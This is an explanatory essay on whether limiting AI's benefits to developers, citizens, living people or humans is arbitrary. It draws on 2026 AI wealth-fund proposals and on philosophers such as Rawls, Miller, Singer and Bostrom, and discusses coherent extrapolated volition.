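# Are arbitrary boundaries around who benefits from AI objectionable?

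## The boundaries in dispute and what "arbitrary" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) could produce a great deal of wealth, as well as medicines, inventions and other goods that are harder to price. Anyone who plans how to share these benefits has to decide who they are for. The *beneficiary set* of an AI system, fund or policy is the group of individuals whose interests its designers mean it to serve for those individuals' own sake. The set's *boundary* is the rule that determines who is in it.

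Four boundaries recur in the debate: around the AI's developers and owners, the citizens of a country, everyone now alive, and all humans. Critics call each of them arbitrary because, they argue, no principle explains why the line runs where it does and excludes the people just outside it. Defenders answer that some line has to be drawn, that people already live with many arbitrary lines, and that a boundary should be judged by how it treats people. Much of this disagreement depends on the word "arbitrary", which has at least three meanings in the debate.

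### Three proposals from 2026

In 2026, a US senator and two leading AI companies each proposed a fund that would spread AI wealth beyond investors.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. Under the bill, any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI business would have to issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company. The shares would go into a fund, and each year Congress could spend an amount equal to 5% of the fund's average market value. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) estimates that this spending could start at more than $1,000 a year for each person.

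The bill does not define who is eligible. Its one sentence on the use of the money provides for "direct payments to the American people" and for a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States", all "in such manner as Congress may provide". These phrases describe two different groups. Sanders's office promised the payment to "everyone in America". Fortune (2026) described checks for "every American", and *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) described dividends to "taxpayers".

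These phrases cover different people. A Brazilian nurse with a green card who works in Houston lives and pays taxes in the United States but is not an American citizen. An American who has retired to Lisbon is one of the American people but is not in America. A toddler in Ohio qualifies under every wording except "taxpayers". A farm worker in California without legal status qualifies under "everyone in America" if the phrase is meant literally, which is far from certain. Congress would have to settle all these cases before the Treasury could send any checks.

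Under any reading of the payment clause, a programmer in Nairobi would get nothing. Yet the findings at the head of the U.S. Senate bill, which give the reasons for it, are about humanity at large. According to them, AI draws its economic value from "humanity's collective intelligence", and the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity". The gap between these reasons and the payments is visible in Ethan Zuckerman's summary of Sanders's reasoning in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), which is that AI rests on the work of the nation's "(and world's)" creators, and so US citizens should share in the proceeds. The bill partly addresses this gap by also giving public commissioners votes inside the AI companies. If they used those votes to slow down dangerous projects, people everywhere would gain, but the payments would still go only, or almost only, to people in the United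 States.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had proposed its own version, a "public wealth fund" that would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no stocks. This boundary is clearer than "the American people". It includes the retiree in Lisbon, who is a citizen, but not the nurse in Houston, who isn't. In June, President Trump spoke even more loosely of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call.

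Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a Public Benefit Fund in October without specifying who would receive money from it. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. It wrote that it "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and gave the effects of AI on workers as one example of a problem the fund could address. The announcement doesn't restrict the money to workers or to Americans. Of the three funds, one has a boundary worded in several incompatible ways, one has a fairly sharp boundary, and this one has no boundary yet.

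### The four boundaries as choices of a set

A little notation makes the boundaries easier to compare. Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first put out in 2014, describes an AI that would learn people's values statistically and act on them together. Call the group whose values count *D*, and write |*D*| for the number of people in it. Each member *d* has a utility function *u_d*, which scores possible outcomes by how well they fit that person's values. Each member's values get the weight 1/|*D*|. In simplified form, the AI looks for the outcome that makes this sum as large as possible:

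*U* = (1/|*D*|) × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*_|*D*|)

The fraction 1/|*D*| gives every member of *D* equal weight but doesn't determine who the members are. If *D* contains everyone alive, a little over 8 billion people, each person's weight is roughly one eight-billionth. If *D* contains only the 340 million or so people of the United States, each of them gets about 24 times as much weight, and everybody else gets none. If *D* contains only seven company founders, each has a weight of one seventh. The formula is identical in all three cases and looks equally egalitarian, so a company that wanted its AI to serve only the owners could use it unchanged.

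The formula also requires a choice about how to treat the people inside *D*. Hibbard discusses building in ideas from John Rawls, the political philosopher who argued that institutions should work to the advantage of the worst-off. That would change how the AI adds up the members' interests, but it would not help anyone outside *D*, however badly off they were.

The four boundaries are then four ways to fill in *D*:

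- **Developers and owners.** *D* holds the people who built the AI or who own a stake in it. Some of the owners are themselves companies, so finding the individuals means looking through one company's shareholders to the next.
- **Citizens.** *D* holds the members of one political community. OpenAI's "every citizen" is the plain case, and Sanders's "American people" is a close relative.
- **People now alive.** *D* holds everyone living at some date, wherever they live. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a superintelligence do what existing humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought longer, starts from this set.
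- **Humans.** *D* holds all members of the species, including those not yet born. Hibbard takes something like this view of the people who build advanced AI: in his preface he argues that they represent the interests of "all future humans".

The last three sets nest inside one another, if "citizens" means living citizens. The first does not fit neatly into the series, because a company's owners may live in many countries and be a minority of the people in each.

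Someone with a weight of zero can still receive some benefit. If *D* is the population of the United States, and the nurse in Houston cares about her mother in Recife, then an AI that serves the nurse has a reason to help her mother. But the mother counts only because the nurse cares about her, and the AI would lose that reason if the nurse stopped caring. This is why the definition of a beneficiary set includes the words "for their own sake".

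The same notation fits a fund that pays equal dividends, where each member receives the fraction 1/|*D*| of the pot. Every new member makes everyone else's payment smaller, so a narrow boundary leaves more money for the people inside it. But if an AI discovers how to make a cheap vaccine, a country can share the recipe with the rest of the world and still have all of it. Keeping the recipe within a narrow boundary may save the people inside nothing, and whoever draws that boundary needs some other reason for it.

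Vagueness about *D* is older than any of these funds. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, nearly all of them from after 2016. Forty-one referred to benefits, well-being or the common good, but few explained what they meant by it, and they differed on who should benefit. Private companies tended to name their customers. Jobin and colleagues cite six documents for "humanity", four for "everyone" and two for both. Others named "society", "as many people as possible", the "planet" or the environment, and one named "all sentient creatures". At least one document was itself inconsistent, since it is cited for "humanity", "as many people as possible" and the "planet".

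These are very different instructions when written in the notation. "Customers" is a set that a company can look up in its billing records. "All sentient creatures" is a set whose membership biologists and philosophers still dispute. "As many people as possible" is a request to make *D* large and does not specify a set. Such principles could be worded loosely because no payment depended on the wording. A fund manager with dividends to send out will soon need a precise definition of who receives them.

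### Standing, share and say

A boundary can deny someone moral standing, a share, or a say. A person has *moral standing* if her interests count for their own sake in deciding what to do. She has a *share* if she receives some of the benefits. She has a *say* if she takes part in the decision, for example by voting. Arguments about who benefits from AI often shift between the three, but it is easy to find cases where someone has one and lacks another.

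Small children are the familiar case of people who have a share but no say. Hardly anyone doubts that an infant's interests matter, and the phrase "every man, woman and child" in Sanders's bill would give infants a share, but they can't vote for the Congress that sets the terms. Even adults would get a share in the fund with very little say in the companies, because a commission of seven, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent, would cast all the votes that come with the fund's stock. The programmer in Nairobi has standing too, presumably also under the bill, which says that AI wealth must benefit humanity, but she has no share of the dividends and no say over them.

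Anthropic's corporate structure deliberately separates a share of the company's profits from a say in its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells stock to the public, describes one class of stock, Class N, with the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no voting rights. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. A company of the seven co-founders holds the only share of another class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. The founders also have other equity, so as individuals they have both a share and a say. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have a say without a share, because they elect a majority of the board and Anthropic requires them to have no financial interest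 in the outcome.

Amazon's stake also shows that an entity can have a share in the benefits of AI without having moral standing. On most views, how a corporation fares matters only because it affects people such as its shareholders, workers and customers.

Of the three, share is the one at issue in disputes over beneficiaries. Denying people a share does not always deny their standing. A teachers' pension fund pays only retired teachers, but this does not imply that nurses matter less, and nurses have a pension fund of their own. Exclusion looks much more like a denial of standing when the excluded group has no alternative. If a single AI system were so powerful that its goals settled how everyone lives, and its designers left a group out of *D*, the system would give that group's interests no weight of their own, and no other system would exist to protect them. Denying the group a share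 would then come very close to denying its standing. Comparing a national dividend to a pension fund is therefore not enough to justify a national boundary around the beneficiaries of a superintelligence.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

A boundary has an *arbitrary basis* when the feature it uses is morally irrelevant to the benefit. For example, an employer who pays brown-eyed staff more than blue-eyed staff is using an arbitrary basis, because eye colour has nothing to do with what wages are for.

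The words "to the benefit" matter because few features are irrelevant to everything. A clinic that tests tinted contact lenses, for example, may have good reason to recruit by eye colour. The same boundary could look sensible for one purpose and absurd for another, so a critic who calls a basis arbitrary needs to say what the benefit is for. People disagree about this in the case of AI wealth. If the payments are a return on investment, then having invested is relevant. If they compensate people whose writing, music or code was used to train the models, the relevant feature is having made some of it, as many Kenyans have. If they make up for lost wages, the relevant feature is having lost wages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had this last purpose in mind when he wrote, in an essay quoted by Roll Call, that long-term income support may become necessary for "a significant fraction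 of the labor force".

The voting age illustrates *arbitrary placement*, where the feature is relevant but the exact cut-off could as well be somewhat higher or lower. Maturity is a reasonable basis for letting people vote, but it develops gradually, and nobody can point to a change that happens at 18 and not at 17. Legislators pick 18 because they need a number officials can check against a birth certificate.

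Sanders's bill contains many such numbers. Its tax applies to companies whose AI receipts exceed $200 million. Those receipts include money from developing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (individual arithmetic steps). A company's size and the scale of its models are plausibly relevant to whether the public should own part of it, but a threshold of $190 million or $210 million would have worked about as well. The drafters seem to have known that the computing figure was a proxy, because the bill instructs the Treasury Secretary to adjust it every year as training methods become more efficient.

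Moving a cut-off leaves it arbitrary. If Congress lowered the figure to $190 million, a company with $191 million in receipts would have the same complaint. Congress can, however, reduce the difference in treatment at the line. As the bill stands, a company with receipts slightly under $200 million gives up nothing, while one slightly over must give the Treasury half of its equity. This is a *cliff edge*, a large difference in treatment between two nearly identical cases. A tax that started at zero and rose with receipts would still have an arbitrary starting point, but a company just above it would have much less to complain about.

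A boundary is set by *arbitrary power* when it is at the discretion of people who need not answer to those it affects. A border official has this power if he admits whomever he likes, follows no published rule, gives no reasons, and the people he turns away cannot appeal. Even if he is kind, has good judgment and admits exactly the people a fair rule would admit, the travellers still have a grievance, because their entry depends on his mood and they have no remedy if it changes.

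The natural charge against Anthropic's fund is that it involves arbitrary power. Under the company's share registration, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the board "will determine the allocations and distributions" until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Zinner explains that shareholders elect three of the seven directors, in a vote where the founders hold a majority, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The existing trustees appoint new trustees. If the board decided to pass over a group of displaced call-centre workers in Manila, those workers would have no vote at any of these stages.

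Two facts weaken the charge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies with a social purpose, so it has a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against "the long-term benefit of humanity". It has also promised to publish more about how the fund will work. Neither gives the workers in Manila a way to challenge a decision, but a governance structure could, depending on its terms.

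Power can also be arbitrary towards some people and not others. Congress, which answers to American voters, would fill in the details of the Sanders dividend. An American citizen who thinks the rules are unfair can vote against her representative, but the nurse in Houston, who has lived under those rules for years, cannot, and neither can anyone in Nairobi.

The three senses are independent, so a boundary can be arbitrary in one sense but not in another. A voting age set by an elected parliament is arbitrary in its placement. But its basis is sound, and the parliament answers to the public, though not yet to people too young to vote. If Anthropic's board paid an income to everyone who loses a job to AI, the basis would be highly relevant, but the board's power to stop the payments the next year would still be arbitrary. The placement of citizenship's boundary is hard to fault, since in nearly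 every case a person either is a citizen of a country or is not. Critics object to its basis, because most people hold their citizenship through the accident of where they were born, or to whom.

These problems have different remedies. Tapering benefits gradually helps with a cliff edge, and elections or courts of appeal help with unchecked discretion, but neither makes an irrelevant feature relevant. If an assembly of the whole world voted to pay AI dividends only to people with blue eyes, the vote would deal with the problem of arbitrary power, but the brown-eyed majority could still object that they were excluded because of an irrelevant feature.

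## The charge that no boundary has principled grounds

Critics who call the boundaries around AI's benefits arbitrary are mostly attacking their basis. They think that owning shares, holding a passport or belonging to a species is the wrong sort of fact to decide who gains. The charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Giving a large benefit to some individuals and not to others requires a morally relevant difference between them.
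2. No boundary that anyone has proposed marks such a difference.
3. Therefore every proposed boundary is unjustified.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the argument is about every boundary, so a single boundary with a relevant basis would refute it.

### When a benefit needs a justification

Something close to the first premise has wide support. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who disagree about justice can still agree that institutions are just only if "no arbitrary distinctions are made between persons" in assigning basic rights and duties. A libertarian and a socialist could both accept this, because it leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary. Some theorists have concluded that equality is an empty idea, on the grounds that a rule to treat like cases alike gives no guidance until someone has decided which cases are alike. *Equality in Law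 and Philosophy*, an article in the journal *Inquiry*, examines this position. So the first premise puts a burden of proof on whoever draws a boundary, but it can't show that any particular boundary is arbitrary.

Even as a burden of proof, the premise has exceptions. A woman who leaves her piano to one niece does not owe the other niece proof of a morally relevant difference. A *Study Guide* to the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* distinguishes treating individuals worse than their moral status requires from treating some better than it requires. A company could use this distinction to defend its donations. If Anthropic's board gave $50 million to a hospital in Cleveland, it would not obviously have wronged the hospitals in Toledo.

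That defence works only if the benefit belongs to the giver, and Sanders denies that this is true of half the stock of the large AI companies. The defence also gets weaker as the stakes rise. If a superintelligence determined how everyone lives, the first premise would be hard to reject, and the argument would then depend on the second.

### From talents to birthplace

Much of the support for the second premise goes back to Rawls, who called the distribution of natural talents "arbitrary from a moral point of view". In an unregulated market, a child of rich parents has better prospects than an equally able child of poor parents, though the richer child has done nothing to deserve the advantage. Good public schools might remove that advantage, and incomes would then depend more on talent, but nobody deserves to be born with a gift for surgery either. Rawls concluded that neither class nor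 talent gives a person a claim to a larger share.

Rawls still allowed talent to affect what people receive. On his view, surgeons can earn more than porters if this makes the worst-off people better off than they would otherwise be. He regarded the distribution of talents as a natural fact, not an injustice, and thought justice concerns what institutions do about it. So a feature that is arbitrary in Rawls's sense cannot justify an inequality by itself, though something else might justify that inequality.

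*Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, turns this reasoning against Rawls. It questions his demand that society secure equal prospects for equally talented people, because meeting that demand takes resources that could go to the poor. If talent is as arbitrary as class, a person at the bottom has little reason to care which of the two put her there.

In Rawls's thought experiment, the *original position*, people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be, but they know they all belong to the same society. In 1987 the political theorist Joseph Carens dropped that restriction. He compared citizenship in a rich democracy to feudal privilege, since people inherit both and both greatly improve their prospects. *Political Philosophy* (2022), also a set of course notes, explains his reasoning with the question "what could be more arbitrary than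 where you are born?" If representatives of the whole world met in the original position, they would also have to choose rules about borders, and Carens thought they would choose largely open ones.

Carens was arguing about who may move, but Kok-Chor Tan describes how the same thought applies to who gets what. On this view, if citizenship is a matter of luck and yet shapes a person's options throughout life, some global principle of distribution should reduce the resulting inequalities. OpenAI's proposed fund for "every citizen" would give a stake to a programmer in Austin but not to an equally skilled programmer in Nairobi, usually because of where each was born. Critics can make the same argument about time and species, since nobody chooses the century or species they are born into.

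The boundary around developers and owners does best on this test, because engineers chose to work on AI and investors chose to put money into it. A critic can answer that the talent, schooling and capital behind those choices were largely luck, which takes the argument back to Rawls. Still, few critics of national boundaries would prefer a boundary around seven founders, even though the founders chose their role and most citizens did not, so something other than lack of choice must explain their view.

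### Unchosen features that are relevant

David Miller, a political philosopher who defends the moral importance of nationality, thinks the argument from birthplace exploits an ambiguity. He explains why in a reply to his critic Nils Holtug, available as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*. A feature can be morally arbitrary because the person did not choose it, or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. Only the second meaning matches what the previous section called an arbitrary basis. People don't choose their eye colour, but it is relevant to casting if a film script describes a character as blue-eyed. Similarly, a child born deaf did not choose to be deaf, but her deafness is an excellent reason to give her help that other children don't get.

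On Miller's account, the fact that people do not choose their nationality does not show that nationality is irrelevant. That conclusion also needs a principle about which features matter, and he complains that cosmopolitans (people who want principles of equality to apply across the whole world) had left it out. For the same reason, he thinks the word "arbitrary", in the sense of "irrelevant", has "no independent justificatory force". People who already believe that compatriots have special duties to each other will regard nationality as relevant, and calling it arbitrary gives them no reason to change their minds.

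Knight (2011), in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, tries to supply the missing principle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Everyone has a claim to equal consideration.
- Equal consideration rules out making people worse off because of their race or sex.
- What makes race and sex unacceptable grounds for this is that people are not responsible for them.
- Therefore nobody should be worse off because of something for which they are not responsible.

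Knight objects to unchosen disadvantage, whereas earlier versions of the argument objected to different treatment. Disability is therefore no longer a counterexample, because extra help for a deaf child removes a disadvantage she did nothing to cause. This is a form of luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be equally well off except where differences reflect choices they are responsible for.

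The weak point is the claim about race and sex, which Knight himself calls the most controversial part. Racial discrimination could instead be wrong because race has nothing to do with what jobs or medical care are for. An employer who refuses to hire Catholics seems to wrong a recent convert as much as someone raised in the faith, although the convert chose her religion. Knight replies that a belief should affect people's shares only through what it leads them to do, such as working harder. That seems right, but it concedes that a feature can be an unfair ground for inequality even when people chose it. Miller is therefore right that "unchosen" and "irrelevant" are different. Knight has shown that cosmopolitans can connect them with a principle that many people find plausible, though Miller doesn't have to accept it.

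Even if he did, not every boundary around citizens would be unfair by Knight's principle, which concerns how well off people are overall. Suppose Kenya set up an AI fund that paid dividends only to Kenyans. The fund would exclude Swiss bankers and reduce the disadvantage of having been born in Kenya, though it would also exclude poorer people in South Sudan. An American fund of the same design would mostly benefit people who are already rich by world standards. Whether a citizens-only fund is unfair by Knight's principle therefore depends a good deal on how well off its citizens are compared with the people it excludes.

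It may also depend on the benefit. Holtug, in *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011), criticises Miller for caring too little about people who are worse off than others around the world. One of his examples, as Miller reports it, is a society that discovers vitamins that let people live for 400 years and could easily share them, but refuses because people elsewhere already have good enough lives. Miller, whose theory of global justice requires only that everyone's basic human rights be secure, suggests that if the refusal is unjust, this is because the discovery has changed what counts as a decent human life on both sides of the border. By that reasoning, a country might be free to keep an AI dividend for its citizens but have to share an AI-designed medicine.

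### The parity argument

Critics can also challenge a boundary without any theory of luck. They can point to an expansion their opponent already accepts and ask why the same reasons don't require another. If a company's AI should benefit people outside the company, why only those in the same country? If it should benefit foreigners, why only those now alive, or only humans? Singer connects these questions in *Practical Ethics*, where he treats the plight of refugees as a question about "the boundaries of our moral community", like his earlier questions about species and intellectual capacity.

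A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discussed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in its early years, asked why the AI in Yudkowsky's proposal should work from the wishes of present humans and not from those of future or past people, mammals, males or Yudkowsky's friends. Many replies missed the commenter's clarification that the question was why descendants and elephants should count only if present humans happen to care about them, as the nurse's mother in Recife counted only through her daughter.

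Moret develops this argument in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He imagines "CEO-CEV", in which the AI extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory built it, and "men-CEV", which leaves out women. A defender of either could say that the executive, or men in general, would want to look after everyone after enough reflection. Moret answers that they might, but everyone else would be staking their future on it. If they didn't come to want this, nothing else in the AI's goals would protect the people left out. Hardly anyone would accept that risk if a version of CEV covering all humans were available.

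Moret then argues that a humans-only CEV puts pigs, and any future digital minds that can feel, in the same position of depending on what others come to care about. He thinks their position would be more dangerous, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already treat many animals terribly. According to the *Study Guide*, factory farms impose huge suffering on more than 80 billion land animals each year. The designers also can't leave the AI to decide whom to include. Moret adopts Seth Baum's point that someone must decide whose views or interests the system starts from before it can work anything out.

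His alternative would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, adding new ones as they come into existence. He calls the reasons for it *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons could outweigh them. If his alternative were much harder to build safely, for example, the humans-only version might still be the better choice. So designers could still be justified in leaving pigs out, but the parity argument implies that they need a reason that would not also permit leaving out women.

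Some common excuses fail that test. "Humans will look after the animals" has the same form as "the chief executive will look after the humans". If humans may keep the benefits because humans built the AI, then the particular humans who built it have an even stronger claim. "We have to stop somewhere" could be used to defend any boundary, including one around the laboratory. Yudkowsky's own answer appeals to who can support or obstruct the project. It differs from these excuses because it does not claim that animals matter less.

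But the argument works only against people whose reason for widening the circle also applies to those they still leave out. Suppose someone moves from developers to citizens because people outside the company also have lives that can go well or badly. This reason also covers the programmer in Nairobi, people born in 2100 and pigs. Suppose instead that the public deserves a share because it wrote the text from which the models learned. That reason covers many Kenyans, but not pigs or babies. If the reason is that taxpayers funded the universities and courts on which the company relied, it may cover few people outside the country. Someone who gives either of the last two reasons can leave out some sentient beings without having to accept a boundary around the developers. The parity argument doesn't refute these reasons, though they may fail on other grounds.

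The argument also leaves open whether to widen the circle or narrow it. When Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of women's rights in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor replied with an anonymous satire, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. Singer (1986) recounts in *All Animals Are Equal* that Taylor argued that if her reasoning was sound for women, it was sound for dogs, cats and horses. Since rights for animals were absurd, he inferred, her reasoning must be unsound for women too. Taylor was using a parity argument to narrow the circle. A participant in the LessWrong discussion did much the same when he said the AI should ideally extrapolate his values alone. That position is consistent, but most people are far more confident that it is wrong than that pigs don't count, so the argument gives them some reason to widen the circle.

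"Arbitrary" can also change meaning in these discussions. The LessWrong post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes starting CEV from a small group, such as Nobel Prize winners, and rejects the AI's own programmers as "too arbitrary to gather sufficient support". That objection is a prediction about which group people would accept. A Nobel Prize in chemistry might help a group win support without making the winner's interests matter more than another chemist's.

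### Whether the capacity for interests is a principled limit

If the reasons to widen the circle applied without limit, the parity argument would absurdly require designers to justify leaving out stones. Singer's 1974 essay offers a limit based on the capacity to suffer. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it can't suffer and so has none. A mouse does have an interest in not being kicked along the road, because it would suffer.

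Singer calls *sentience*, his shorthand for the capacity to suffer or to experience enjoyment, "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". He thinks a boundary at intelligence would be arbitrary because it would ignore the interests of some beings that have them. It would also fail to match the species boundary. As McMahan (2000), in *Animal Ethics*, points out, some humans have psychological capacities that can never be higher than those of certain animals. If Singer is right, a boundary at sentience ignores no interests, because beings that aren't sentient have none.

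Joseph Moore, in *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?* (2023), rejects Peter Singer's view that moral concern should extend only to beings that can feel. He argues that sunlight is good for a typical plant, and a bath of pure alcohol is bad for a typical bacterium, whether or not either feels anything. He draws on Aristotle, who thought that every living thing does well when it fulfils its natural functions, such as growth and reproduction. If so, plants can be better or worse off, and Singer's limit excludes them as arbitrarily as a speciesist excludes pigs.

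In a comment on Moore's essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered that rain is bad for a laptop in much the same way. It stops the laptop from working, but nobody protects a laptop for its own sake, because it has no "sake". He thinks the same is true of a houseplant. Moore replied that damage to a laptop is bad only relative to its users' purposes, whereas rain can be good for a plant even if it is good for nobody else. That seems to be a real difference. But Moore said he was talking about benefit in a bare sense and took no stand on whether a plant's benefits give anyone a moral reason to act, so his examples do not show that a plant belongs in a beneficiary set.

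The dispute doesn't undermine Singer's claim that something without interests cannot belong to a beneficiary set. Moore and Singer could agree on that while disagreeing about whether mushrooms have interests. But Singer must separately defend the claim that only sentient beings have interests, and for that he needs a theory of well-being.

The second premise is therefore false as a claim about every possible boundary, because a boundary around all beings with interests has a relevant basis. It is also false as a claim about only the boundaries people have proposed, since Moret proposes a boundary of this kind and one of the AI ethics documents that Jobin and colleagues collected names "all sentient creatures". This does little to defend the four main boundaries, because all four exclude many beings that have interests. A critic can stop claiming that every boundary lacks a relevant basis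 and still make the charge against each of these four.

The wider boundary would also be somewhat arbitrary. Biologists can't say for certain which animals are sentient, and nobody knows whether some future digital minds will be. Moret would include anything with a "non-negligible" chance of sentience, so somebody would have to decide whether one chance in a hundred is negligible, or one in ten thousand. The exact cutoff would be arbitrary even though the basis for it is relevant, as with the voting age.

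It is a larger step from saying that only beings with interests can count to saying that they must all count equally. Singer takes it with a principle of equal consideration, which gives the same weight to similar interests whoever has them. The *Study Guide* tests this principle with a hypothetical pill that confers normal human intelligence. The pill could go to a pig or to a disabled human whose abilities match the pig's, and each would benefit equally. Singer's approach implies that it makes no difference which of them gets it. Many people would give it to the human because they think curing a disability matters more than enhancing a healthy animal. If they are right, species may matter in some way that Singer leaves out. But the example doesn't show that the pig's interests count for nothing, as a boundary that excludes the pig altogether would require.

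### Standing and shares

Singer's argument is about moral standing, and he says that equal consideration does not mean equal treatment. A pig can't vote, so giving it a right to vote makes no sense, and neither does sending it a dividend. Equal consideration would require people to take the pig's suffering as seriously as similar suffering in a human. An AI developer might meet that requirement by designing better farms, or by making meat without animals.

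Sentience is even less useful for deciding shares among humans. The programmers in Austin and Nairobi are both sentient, so sentience can't explain why only one of them should get a check, but it doesn't prove that they should get equal checks either. One may have contributed more, need the money more, or have been promised money by whoever runs the fund. Any of these could be the relevant difference that the first premise requires, and none implies that the other programmer matters less.

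Equal consideration would not necessarily lead to equal shares for all humans. Suppose a fund has $340 billion to pay out in a year. It could give $1,000 to every person in the United States, or a little over $40 to everyone alive. It could also give $1,000 to each of the 340 million poorest people in the world, for whom the money would do far more than for the average American. If the only aim were to satisfy similar interests equally, the third plan would probably be best, and it would exclude more than 95% of humanity.

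## Developers and citizens: contribution, ownership and shared membership

People who defend limiting AI's benefits to developers and owners, or to citizens, usually point to something that sets the group apart. Developers and owners built the AI, own it or risked money on it. Citizens live under one state and decide together what it does. If any of these facts is a reason to give someone a share, it should count for everyone it applies to, including an AI company's suppliers, data workers and users abroad.

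### Credit for building AI

The simplest argument for developers is that they did the work. One commenter argued along these lines in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, a LessWrong discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's defence of shareholder-owned AI companies. The commenter reasoned that a good AI product makes life slightly better for hundreds of millions of people, so its staff become rich if they keep a small fraction of that value. The commenter thought this fair because few people have the skill and focus to do the job.

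Many other people did some of the work. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders credits "the creative work of tens of millions of people", almost none of whom have worked for an AI company. Engineers in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used to train the models, using machines from the Netherlands. In 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, had labelled violent and abusive text for an OpenAI contractor.

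The owners can answer that the company has already paid its suppliers. This answer works well against the Taiwanese chipmakers, who have strong bargaining power and make large profits. It works less well against the Kenyan workers, who accepted low wages because they had few better options. And it doesn't apply to most of the writers and programmers whose text went into the training data, because they have received nothing.

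What those writers deserve depends on how one measures a contribution. One method, the Shapley value from game theory, credits each contributor with the value added when they join a project, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Suppose a model needs one laboratory and text from at least 900 of 1,000 writers. The laboratory completes the project only if at least 900 writers have joined before it. That happens in about 10% of the orders, so the laboratory earns about 10% of the value and the writers share the rest. If the model needs text from only 100 of the 1,000, the laboratory earns about 90%.

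In both cases the project would fail without the writers as a group, though it would succeed without any particular one. A writer can therefore contribute without being individually necessary. The writers' joint claim depends on how much of the world's text the models need, which is an empirical question. With tens of millions of writers, each one's share would be tiny even if their joint share were most of the value.

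Owners can also reply that learning from freely available material creates no debt. A novelist who taught herself to write in a public library doesn't owe the library a share of her royalties. But this reply also weakens countries' claims. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* argues that large AI firms should give equity to a British fund because AI rests on "decades of taxpayer-funded scientific research", universities and the rule of law. If a blogger has no claim because she published for anyone to use, it is hard to see why taxpayers have one for research their governments published on the same terms.

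If contribution determines who should benefit, the beneficiaries would therefore include the engineers, the data workers in Nairobi, and anyone whose code or prose was useful. The toddler in Ohio would be left out, and dead authors would get a good deal of credit. None of the four boundaries comes close to matching this strange group.

### Ownership and the freedom to give

Owners can defend their shares without showing that they deserve them, by arguing that they acquired them under rules everyone relied on and that the state should not change those rules afterwards. This argument clearly applies to Sanders's plan. Explaining to reporters how Americans would come to own half the stock, he said, "We're not buying it. We're getting it", according to Fortune. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he couldn't support a 50%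 stake. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists property rights and the risk of scaring off investors among the objections to the plan.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) makes the fullest recent case for ownership. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Bostrom would leave its development to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy, and the host government would promise not to nationalise them. Because property law is old and well tested, he expects it to hold up better under strain than an institution designed for AGI. Powerful people who held shares would also have a personal reason to defend the rules.

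Bostrom adds an argument from fairness. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of them from ownership. He compares this with stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans held equal stakes and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership around the world is 0.90 to 0.92, which is less unequal even before governments tax the profits and spend the money on their own people.

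This is a good argument against anyone who assumes that "public" means "inclusive". But the figure for all stocks is a poor guide to AI companies, where founders and early investors hold large blocks. The comparison also treats bought shares like free ones. The programmer in Nairobi can perhaps buy stock through a broker, but $1,000 of it costs her $1,000, and she gains only if the price later rises more than the market expects. An American would get a stake in Sanders's fund without paying. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence over the companies, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

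Respect for property also doesn't determine where the money goes. In the LessWrong discussion, someone defending the model argued for a presumption against confiscating what people earned under existing rules, but accepted that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by taking an extra 10% of incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. If owners accept such taxes, a legislature still has to decide who benefits from the revenue.

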